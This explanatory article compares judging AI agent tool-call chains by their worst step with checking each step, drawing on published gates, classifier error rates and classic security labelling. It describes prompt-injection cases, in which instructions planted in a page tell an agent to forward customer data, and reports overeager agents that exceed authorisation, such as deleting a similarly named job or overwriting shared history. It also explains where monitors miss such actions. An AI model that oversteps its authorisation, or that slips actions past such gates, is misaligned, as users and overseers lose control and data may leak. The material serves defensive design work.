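# Authorising chains of AI agent tool calls: judge the whole chain by its worst step, or check each step?

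## What does a gate on an agent's tool calls decide?

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as looking up a record, running a program, changing a file or sending a message. It takes each action through a tool call, which is one request to an outside function such as a database or a mail server. Most tasks take several calls, and the sequence of calls an agent makes to complete one task is a chain. Because some calls can do damage, organisations put a gate between the agent and its tools. Before a call runs, the gate decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person.

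A gate can follow one of two rules. The per-step rule evaluates each tool call separately, based on what that call would do in its context. The worst-case rule evaluates the whole chain based on the most serious action, or the strictest restriction, in any of its steps.

Someone in a finance department might ask an agent to summarise last month's refunds and send the summary to the firm's outside accountant. The agent reads the internal refund policy, queries the customer database, runs a script that totals the refunds and saves a draft, and emails the draft to the accountant. All four calls are ordinary, but the last one sends company data outside the company.

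### Between the request and the action

A language model produces text and cannot open a database by itself. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's manual for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only writes a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. For the refund query, that might be the name of the database tool, a table and two dates. Separate software then runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either writes another request, which repeats the process, or gives its answer.

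The full chain does not exist when the work begins. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* says that an agent picks its next tool according to the current state of the task. That state changes with every result. If the policy page puts partial refunds in a separate category, the agent will write a different script. If the database query comes back empty, the agent may make a fifth call, to another table.

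The natural place for a gate is the pause between the written request and its execution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls it the policy enforcement point, where the system around the model authorises what the model proposes. The review treats a model as an unreliable judge of its own authority because it may have misread the task or picked up an instruction that an outsider planted in a document, not because it is assumed to be malicious. The review also defines tool calls broadly, to include reading and computing as well as writing and sending. On that definition, all four calls of the refund chain go through the gate, even the one that opens a policy page.

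A conventional software permission may cover sending email in general, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, it leaves out the recipient, the limits on content and the task. The refund email is harmless if it goes to the accountant with a one-page summary, but it is a serious leak if it goes to a mistyped address with the customer table attached. Both calls use the same tool, so a gate can only distinguish them if it checks the call's arguments and has some information about the task.

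A gate also has to receive a call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's software usually receives the request and the result together, after the call has run. An office's gate cannot stop such a call, so the office can only decide beforehand whether to switch the tool on.

### Three outcomes and two errors

If the gate allows a call, the call runs and the result goes to the model. If the gate refuses, the call doesn't run, and the model typically gets a message saying so. It may then try another way or give up. If the gate requires approval, the call waits for a person to decide. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that there always be a human who can deny a call. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator,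 IMDA, suggests denying an action by default when the people who should approve it can't be reached.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false refusal stops a legitimate call or chain that somebody wanted, such as an email sending a correct summary to a real accountant. A miss allows a call or chain that the gate should have stopped, such as the same email with the whole customer table attached. A gate can avoid all misses by refusing everything, or all false refusals by allowing everything, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

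In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) tested a gate that hides risky tools from the model until the task both needs them and has the required authorisation. They counted the risky tools that remained visible and also measured an over-block rate, which is the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because a tool they legitimately needed never appeared.

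Asking a person is not an error in itself, but it takes up their time, and they can also make either mistake, especially after approving dozens of calls. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. The gate therefore needs a way to decide which calls to send to a person.

### Four action classes

The usual approach is to rank actions by how serious their consequences can be, and each rank is called an action class. The four-level scale below is illustrative; a real organisation would set the boundaries between levels to fit its own data and tools.

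| Action class | What the call does | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads public material | Lets it run |
| 1 | Reads internal material, or makes an easily undone change | Lets it run |
| 2 | Reads confidential material, or changes shared records | Sends it to an automatic reviewer |
| 3 | Sends data outside, pays, deletes, or does anything else that nobody can undo | Asks a person |

An automatic reviewer is a second program, often another language model, that checks the call in a person's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that uses one.

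Published schemes use similar criteria. OpenAI recommends rating each tool low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It recommends involving a person in large refunds or payments, at least until there is more confidence in the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advise sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest requiring approval from several agents when the stakes are moderate, and from a person as well when they are high. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a call needs human approval. That seems right, since an agent that rated its own calls could avoid review by rating them low risk.

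Sending an email to an outsider ranks near the top of most of these schemes. IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible, along with making payments and permanently deleting data, and Iyer and Babu put it in the highest of their three tiers.

There is less agreement about tool calls that only read data. Iyer and Babu place read-only tools in their lowest tier, and CodeBuddy, a Tencent programming agent that IMDA presents as a case study, reads files without approval. The four-class scale is stricter because it classifies reads by how confidential the data is, which puts a query to the customer database in class 2. This means more reviews. The argument for them is that once an agent has read confidential data, that data can appear in anything the agent sends later.

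Some calls fall between two risk levels. When Iyer and Babu had two people label the same set of tools, they disagreed over whether creating a draft was low or medium risk, and over a calendar update that could move a legal deadline. The researchers used the higher label each time, reasoning that a label that is too high only adds a check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool. This argument suits a gate that checks one call at a time. Under the worst-case rule, a label that is too high does more harm, because it also raises the class of every other call in the chain.

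Missing labels have the same effect. Tools that follow the Model Context Protocol can carry hints about their behaviour, such as whether they only read data or interact with outside systems, and client software can use these hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation. Maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that a tool without hints is treated by default as one that changes things, may destroy them and reaches outside systems. Many tool servers provide no hints. A gate that applied these defaults would put an unlabelled tool that only reads pages in class 3, and the worst-case rule would then raise the whole chain to that class. Hints aren't always reliable either, since a dishonest server can describe a tool that deletes data as read-only.

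The class numbers are only ranks, so class 2 is not twice as bad as class 1. Iyer and Babu's method has to add up risk along a path of calls. They therefore give their tiers penalties of 0, 1 and 4, so that one irreversible step outweighs two reversible changes. The worst-case rule doesn't need weights because it uses only the highest class in the chain.

### The refund chain under each rule

The four calls in the refund chain have classes 1, 2, 1 and 3. The policy page is internal, the customer database is confidential, the script makes a draft that anyone can delete, and the email leaves the company.

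Under the per-step rule, the agent reads the policy page straight away. The database query goes to the automatic reviewer, which approves it because it requests refund records for a task about refunds. The script then runs. When the agent requests to send the email, the gate pauses for a person's approval, which is needed only this once, just before anything leaves the company. The summary has been written by then, so the person can read it and check the address. If they refuse, the draft is still available to correct or send by hand.

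Under the worst-case rule, the email makes the whole chain class 3, so the gate asks a person before any step runs, even the one involving the policy page. The person sees the request and perhaps a plan, but no summary, so they can hardly catch a wrong total or a stray attachment. If they refuse, the finance department gets nothing. But the agent has not yet queried the customer database, so someone who thinks it never should can object in time. Under the per-step rule, the only human check comes after the query has run.

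Circumstances can also change after an early approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn against systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit the stale approval later. The danger is smaller for a refund summary, which takes minutes, but the approval still comes before most of the facts are known. The worst-case rule also depends on knowing that an email will be sent. The finance department mentions the email in its request, but someone making a vaguer request might not.

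A chain of four calls is short. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the best attempt at each task took a median of 76 calls. The reference solutions to the business tasks in *BizAgentBench* (2026) average 111.8 calls, about 70 of which are database queries, knowledge searches or document reads. Perhaps very few of the calls in a chain can do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed a user account, and the other sent a message to the wrong colleague. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, though, and an office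 agent may well send more email.

The choice of rule matters more as chains grow. If irreversible calls occurred at random at that 0.8% rate, about 3% of four-call chains and 46% of 76-call chains would contain at least one. These shares would be lower if such calls cluster, as they probably do. The worst-case rule would hold up every chain containing an irreversible call before its first step. The per-step rule would let the harmless calls in those chains run, but a 76-call chain would need 76 separate verdicts, and each could be a false refusal or a miss.

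## How do per-step checks work, and how well do people and classifiers apply them?

A gate that checks each step has to judge well many times in a single task. Most of the evidence on how well gates do this comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Their riskier calls are mostly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) rather than emails or customer queries, so the numbers apply only roughly to office work.

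### The case for judging each call

The main argument for the per-step rule is least privilege, the principle that a system component should have only the authority it needs for its current task. Iyer and Babu, who trace the idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, apply it to the tools an agent can use at a given moment. The refund agent doesn't need to send email while it reads the policy page. If somebody has planted an instruction in that page to forward the customer table, an agent without an email tool cannot carry it out, even if the model treats the instruction as genuine. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing authority it does have.

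A single approval for the whole chain works against least privilege. Once a person approves the refund chain as class 3, the agent can send email at any step unless another control limits it.

Judging each call has two more advantages. In the refund chain, refusing the email leaves the finished draft intact, and the gate never has to predict that the agent will try to send an email.

### Tool contracts

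Iyer and Babu's gate applies least privilege mechanically. Each tool has a contract, which is a record of six items: a description, the facts the tool requires before it can run (*R*), the facts it produces (*E*), a cost, a risk level, and a set of authorisation variables (*α*). The authorisation variables are facts that must hold before a risky tool becomes available. The gate keeps a set *s* of the facts established so far and offers a medium-risk or high-risk tool only if

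*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*.

Before each call, *s* must contain everything the tool requires and everything that authorises it. After the call, the gate adds the tool's effects to *s* (giving *s* ∪ *E*) and checks again.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to reply to a colleague's email about a budget. The tool that sends email is high-risk, and its authorisation variable is a confirmed recipient. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the message (which confirms the recipient from verified sender details) and writes a draft. The sending tool appears only after these steps. If the user had asked for a summary of the email instead, the sending tool would never appear.

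In this scheme, user confirmations, verification tools and the system's own checks can establish an authorisation variable, but text the agent retrieves cannot. A line in the refund policy giving a new address for the accountant would therefore not confirm that address. If no trusted tool can supply a missing fact, the gate keeps the risky tool hidden and requests help from the user.

This gate plans ahead to some extent by searching for an efficient, low-risk path to the goal before it selects which tools to offer. The authorisation test, though, needs only the facts established so far.

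Iyer and Babu tested the gate on 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it, with three versions of a hostile instruction planted in each. The agent was a simple program that obeyed any planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool. When it could see all 100 tools, every attack succeeded. When the gate showed only the tools that led towards the goal, 25% of attacks succeeded. Adding the authorisation test cut this to zero, and at the recommended setting no task failed because the gate had withheld a necessary tool. The same drop from 25% to zero occurred with seven real language models.

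The experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would help in practice. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves, and the 25% is the share of tasks (20 of 80) that they gave a dangerous shortcut. When they let planted text forge the authorisation variable, the attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. The gate also doesn't check what the agent does with a tool after releasing it. For example, once somebody confirms the accountant's address, an email with the whole customer table attached meets every condition in the contract.

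Permissions can be too coarse in the same way. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from a task's description which permissions the agent will need. The remaining errors came mainly from the permission labels. A label such as "database_read" would cover both a query for last month's refunds and a much riskier query for every customer's details, and no classifier can separate the two if the label doesn't.

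### Claude Code's auto mode

Contracts require somebody to write down what every tool needs and does. Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a language model to judge calls against a written policy, as Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283.

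Anthropic's manual gives a fixed order of decision, in which the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a particular call, refuse it or insist on a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run.
2. Actions that only read, such as opening or searching files, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder, except for a short list of protected files. Anthropic's reason for exempting these edits is that developers can inspect them afterwards through version control, which records every change.
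3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (several joined together count as one action), web requests and calls to outside tools. Stage one gives a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, stage two looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If the classifier refuses, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to route around the block.

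Auto mode pauses and prompts a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, but the session count keeps running until it triggers a prompt itself. If the person approves the waiting action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is present, the current version blocks the action and lets the agent continue, whereas the original design ended the process.

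The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple reads and searches) and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where an outsider could have planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like an attack. The classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and results. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

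Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it often can't tell where a detail came from. Suppose the finance department asks the agent to email "our accountant" and the agent finds an address in the database. The classifier sees the request and the address, but it can't check that the address belongs to the accountant. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out the results protects the classifier from planted text. More recent versions give the classifier a few extra facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is about to go to a public site.

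If the refund agent ran in auto mode, it would open the policy page without review, assuming the page is a file it can read. The query, the script and the email would go to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks sensitive details in a message unless the user authorised them for that recipient, so it should allow a one-page summary but block the customer table. No person would see the email before it was sent. In the four-class scale used earlier, a class 3 call waits for a person. To get the same check in auto mode, an office would have to add a rule that always asks a person for approval before the email tool runs.

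The original design returned the reason for a block to the agent. In most sessions, the current version returns only a fixed phrase stating that the classifier blocked the call, so the agent can identify the blocked call but has to infer the reason.

### Published error rates

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 come from three sets of calls. An action is overeager when an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident the company logged, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

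| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two makes the system usable by cutting false refusals from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, because even small error rates add up over a long chain. It also releases some dangerous calls that stage one had caught, which more than doubles the misses on both sets. A miss may do much more harm than a false refusal, which Anthropic says typically leads to one retry because the agent can usually try another way.

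The 17% figure is the most relevant of these numbers and the least certain. It is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it misses any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, if an office worker told an agent to "send the accountant whatever she needs", the classifier could correctly identify the customer table as sensitive and still treat the instruction as permission to send it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but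 found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Given the 17% figure, the company says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

### When the request is ambiguous

The following month, an independent group, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), tested auto mode on much harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four maintenance tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some requests named the exact action and target, while others left one or both vague. The systems involved included some where a mistake would do little harm and some that many people shared. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent could change and placed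 similar items beside them that it had to leave alone.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%) and refused 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). The design exempts some actions from the classifier's review, but this only partly explains why unsafe actions were allowed. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and refused 31.9% of the safe ones.

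The classifier was stricter on high-risk requests than on low-risk ones, but not much more accurate. False refusals rose from 9.2% on low-risk requests to 34.8% on high-risk ones, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

The 81% does not correct Anthropic's 17%, because the two miss rates were measured on very different sets of dangerous actions. Anthropic's set came from its own staff's ordinary work, and each action was conspicuous enough for a person to object to it. Ji and colleagues deliberately set up situations in which the right and wrong targets look almost alike, and they also counted actions that the classifier never reviews. They say that the rates are not comparable and that the gap reflects the workload rather than a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

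Neither rate is the chance that an ordinary session ends in harm, because that also depends on how often an agent tries something dangerous. More than half of the attempted actions in the stress test were unsafe, which would be very unusual in everyday work. The test also used only one model and simulated systems, and ran each request once. Another language model judged whether each action was safe, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the same test might now give a lower figure.

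Still, vague requests are common, and they do make dangerous attempts more likely. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,208 differently worded requests through five combinations of agent and model, with approval prompts switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the combination, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Unclear targets were the main cause of wrong-target errors. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to send the refund figures to "the accountant" at a firm that employs two. If the agent picks the wrong one, the email otherwise looks normal, and a gate that checks the call against the request has almost no way to detect the error.

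### Judging the command or its effects

Some misses occur simply because the text of a call may not reveal what the call does. A command that runs a project's clean-up script looks the same whether the script deletes temporary files or the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a gate called Caper that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. Caper records which files the command changed, what protected data it read and where it tried to connect, then sends a short report and the user's request to a language model. The gate keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the earlier state if it refuses.

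The test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, and 102 twins, identical except that the tool was harmless. Without the report, the approving model refused 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it refused 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter classifier could not have achieved both improvements, because nothing in the text distinguishes a dangerous command from its twin.

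Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. But they used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the figure reflects auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships. The tasks also put all the harm inside tools, where a gate that reads only text is weakest.

The method would suit the refund script, since a gate can run it, check the totals and discard the result. It suits the email less well, because a sent message can't be recalled. Caper therefore blocks network access during the trial run and reports the attempted connection instead. Caper covers only shell commands, and an attacker could write a tool that causes harm only after the trial.

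### People as reviewers

The alternative to a classifier is to ask the user, but users of two coding tools approved nearly every request. Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, gives a figure of 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports one week of data from Amazon's coding tool, which asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls. Users approved 97.1% of the requests, and some had switched the prompts off.

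High approval rates don't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97 of them. Testing whether reviewers notice dangerous requests requires planting some among the ones they review.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

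The classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and allowed the other six. It blocked another 800 that testers had approved, and 110 got past both. Using each tester as a second reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if a gate interrupted them twice a day instead of 50 times an hour, but they did poorly even early in the session.

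A finance department may do somewhat better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Most people also find it easier to spot an unfamiliar name in an address line than a clearly dangerous shell command. However, the planted commands were easy cases for a classifier, certainly easier than the ambiguous ones in the stress test. Anthropic's account of the study also gives no false-refusal rate for either the testers or the classifier.

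Anthropic was also measuring its own product, in an announcement explaining why that product would become the default. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar point the next day in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agreed that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

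The other comparisons in the announcement are weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences in the people or their work could explain some of the gap.

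Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack three of its models with planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even with the checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Another hired firm, Apollo Research, tested the classifier itself, which missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

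In November 2026, Amazon's Kiro also introduced an optional language-model review of calls that the user's rules don't cover. In a week of internal use, fixed rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. It settled roughly 97% of those without asking anyone, blocked under 1% and passed about 2% to the user, who therefore had to decide on around six of every 1,000 actions. Giri and Raina don't report how many of the model's verdicts were correct, so these figures show a lighter workload but not how often the model let through calls it should have stopped.

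### Rejected plans and rejected prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task but only 3% of single permission prompts. People may review a chain more carefully when they see it as a plan than when they approve each step. If so, that would favour a gate that asks once at the beginning, as the worst-case rule does.

The rejection rates can't support this conclusion, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. A plan may be incomplete or clumsy, or it may solve the wrong problem. According to Anthropic's manual, the only way to decline on the plan screen is to choose an option to keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so many of the 39% are probably requests for a better draft. People have much less to disagree with in a prompt to run one command.

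A fair comparison would repeat the tester study with plans, hiding a dangerous step in each one and counting how many reviewers removed it. The share might well be higher than 13.6%, since people evidently read plans. But as with any early approval, nobody can check the address or the attachment before the email exists.

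## How is a worst-case gate computed, and when does its verdict differ?

To apply the worst-case rule, a gate needs the action class of each call. If the calls are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and *c* gives the class of each, the class of the chain is

*c*(chain) = max(*c*(*a*₁), …, *c*(*a*ₙ)).

For the refund chain, this is max(1, 2, 1, 3) = 3. The number of serious calls makes no difference, so a chain with one outside email has the same class as a chain with 50.

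### When the two rules agree

Suppose a gate passes anything up to class *t* and stops anything above it. If the gate knows all the steps, both rules pass exactly the same chains:

every *c*(*a*ᵢ) ≤ *t* if and only if *c*(chain) ≤ *t*.

Every step is at or below *t* exactly when the worst step is, because the worst step is one of the steps and no other step ranks higher.

The same holds for a gate with several possible verdicts, as long as a higher class never gets a milder verdict than a lower one. In the refund chain, the strictest verdict on any single call is that a person must approve the email, which is also the verdict on a class 3 chain.

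Judging a chain by its worst step does not by itself catch any chain that per-step checks would let through. The fact that the worst-case rule considers the whole chain is therefore not enough to show that it is safer.

The proof assumes that the gate knows every step in advance, applies the same threshold to each, and looks only at a step's class. Real per-step gates often use more than the class. They may allow an email to the accountant and refuse the same email to a stranger, though both are class 3. Some policies can't be checked one chain at a time. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that finding certain misuses of private information without false alarms requires comparing two runs of the agent.

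### Joined shell commands

Coding agents already use a worst-case rule on a small scale. An agent can join several shell commands on one line, for example with "&&", which runs the next command only if the previous one succeeds. It can then submit the line as one tool call, so the gate receives a short chain before any of it has run.

OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes how Codex handles such a line. The user's rules can allow a command, require a prompt or forbid it. Codex splits the line into separate commands, checks each one against the rules and applies the strictest result to the whole line. In OpenAI's example, the line joins `git add .`, which prepares changed files for saving, to `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. Even if the user has allowed the first command, Codex will not automatically allow the line. This also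 delays the harmless command, but the delay matters little because the agent can resubmit that command as a separate line.

Codex splits a line into steps and judges it by its worst step only if the line consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex doesn't try to work out which commands will run. It treats the whole line as a single command, so a rule that allows `git add` no longer matches it.

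Claude Code's auto mode also counts a joined line as one action, but its classifier reads the line as a whole instead of taking the maximum over its parts. Anthropic wants to prevent an agent from hiding a dangerous operation inside a harmless-looking wrapper. For the same reason, the classifier is supposed to judge the commands in any file that the agent writes and then runs.

Judging the whole line together can reveal dangers that are missed by taking the maximum of the verdicts on each command. One command might read a customer file and pass it to another that posts it on a website. If the user's rules allow both commands, Codex allows the line. A classifier that reads the whole line might detect where the data is going.

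Both products apply this treatment only within a single tool call, and the next call gets a new verdict. They are per-step gates that treat each step as a small chain.

### Where the rules differ

Even when both rules would let the same chains finish, they treat the calls along the way differently.

The most obvious difference is that a per-step gate may stop a chain halfway. That does little harm in the refund chain, but some tasks are worse half done than not started. If an agent closes a customer's old account and then can't get permission to open the new one, the customer is left with no account. The worst-case rule suits such tasks because it settles permission before anything changes.

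A worst-case gate also delays low-class steps, and it delays more of them as chains grow. Suppose the two outside changes in Wang and colleagues' 98-action chain were class 3 and the rest were class 0 or 1. A per-step gate would hold those two calls for a person to review. A worst-case gate would hold all 98, but it would interrupt the person once instead of twice.

The highest class also determines who decides. Under the worst-case rule, the person who approves the email must also judge the database query, which would otherwise go to the automatic reviewer. In a large firm, somebody in finance may know whether the accountant should receive the summary but not whether the query is too broad. A single verdict requires somebody who can answer both questions, a problem that a per-step gate can avoid by sending each question to the right person.

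Finally, checking each step gives more chances for a mistake than a worst-case gate, which gives one verdict on the whole chain. If each call had the 0.4% false-refusal rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, and errors were independent, a harmless chain of 76 calls would have about a 26% chance of at least one false refusal (1 − 0.996⁷⁶).

More verdicts can make missed harm less likely or more likely. Suppose a chain contains two dangerous calls and a per-step gate misses each one 17% of the time, again independently. If the harm requires both calls, the gate lets both through about 3% of the time. If either call is harmful by itself, the gate lets at least one through about 31% of the time.

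A worst-case gate gives fewer verdicts than a per-step gate, but it must still classify every call. If a gate wrongly put 1% of harmless calls in class 3, about 53% of harmless 76-call chains would contain at least one such error. Both rules would interrupt the same chains, but the per-step rule would hold only the mislabelled calls rather than the whole chain. A label that is too low does less damage under the worst-case rule. If a chain has two class 3 calls and the gate underrates one, the other keeps the chain in class 3, while a per-step gate would let the underrated call run.

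### High-water marks

The idea of taking the highest label is much older than AI agents. In 1969, Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described a shared computer for classified government and military work. It ranked files from unclassified to top secret, and each time a user's job opened a file, it updated a running maximum:

new mark = max(old mark, classification of the file).

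Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves at its highest level in a bathtub. It was meant to label new files. If somebody opened a secret file and then wrote a note about lunch, the computer would classify the note as secret. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "rarely underclassifies, and tends to overclassify", especially late in a job.

A job's clearance, not the mark, determined which files it could open. That clearance was the lower of the user's clearance and the terminal's. The cautious choice is therefore the maximum when combining the sensitivity of data and the minimum when combining authority.

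In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) gave ordered labels a mathematical form. In their model, a program may access a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and it has every "need-to-know" category attached to the file. The computer is in a secure state if every current access meets this condition, and a sequence of states is secure if every state in it is secure.

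In their main theorem, Bell and LaPadula prove that a computer stays secure if it starts in a secure state, keeps its labels fixed and allows a new access only if it meets the condition. The proof goes one step at a time, showing that if the previous state was secure and the new accesses pass, the next state is secure too. This works because they define a secure sequence as one in which every state is secure. The theorem supports per-step checks, although later worst-case schemes borrowed its ordered labels.

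They also describe how the guarantee can fail. If a program adds secret material to a file with a lower classification, somebody cleared only for the file's label can then read that material. The refund chain has a similar problem because the agent writes a new document based on customer data. A person or a program has to give that document the right label, which Weissman's high-water mark did automatically.

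The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later applied the maximum to whole computer systems. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), a federal agency rates each type of information low, moderate or high on three counts: the harm from unauthorised disclosure, from unauthorised changes and from loss of access. On each count, the system gets the highest rating of any information it holds.

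One of NIST's examples is a purchasing system that holds sensitive contract information and routine administrative information. The contract information rates moderate for disclosure and changes, and low for loss of access, while the administrative information rates low on all three. The system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information.

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then takes the highest of those three ratings, so the purchasing system is "moderate-impact". A single high rating makes a system "high-impact". NIST's reason is that one of the three kinds of harm usually leads to the others.

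A federal agency uses the maximum to choose a set of safeguards, which it can then tailor. If a power plant's control system holds vital sensor data, a routine office memo on the same system gets strong protection too. That costs money, but people can still use the memo. A gate for AI agents uses the maximum to decide whether work may go ahead, so rating something too high does more harm.

NIST also assumes that the ratings of the information are an adequate worst case for the whole system, so agencies need not rate the programs separately. This assumption is much harder to justify for an AI agent, because most of the risk lies in what the agent does with the information.

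### The Most Restrictive Set algorithm

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built these ideas into a gate for agents, described in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. Before a session begins, their Most Restrictive Set algorithm examines all the tools the agent has requested. It then either produces one policy for the whole session or rejects the request and identifies the conflict. The algorithm follows the "strictest restriction" version of the worst-case rule, because it combines restrictions on tools instead of ranking the consequences of actions.

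Every tool has a policy with six parts.

| Part of the policy | What it records | How the algorithm combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Safeguards from a NIST catalogue, each set to allow, restrict or deny | Takes the strictest setting of each |
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles: public, internal, confidential or restricted | Takes the highest |
| Transmission ban | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation | Applies any ban to the whole chain |
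| Direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally | Looks for any tool that sends data out |
| Network zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run | Keeps only the zones that all the tools share |
| Session lifetime | The longest permitted session | Takes the shortest |

The algorithm has four steps, and each can reject the chain:

1. **Compatibility check.** The algorithm looks for direct contradictions, such as one policy that bans sending data outside and another that explicitly permits use of the public internet. It also runs an early version of the data-flow test in step 3.
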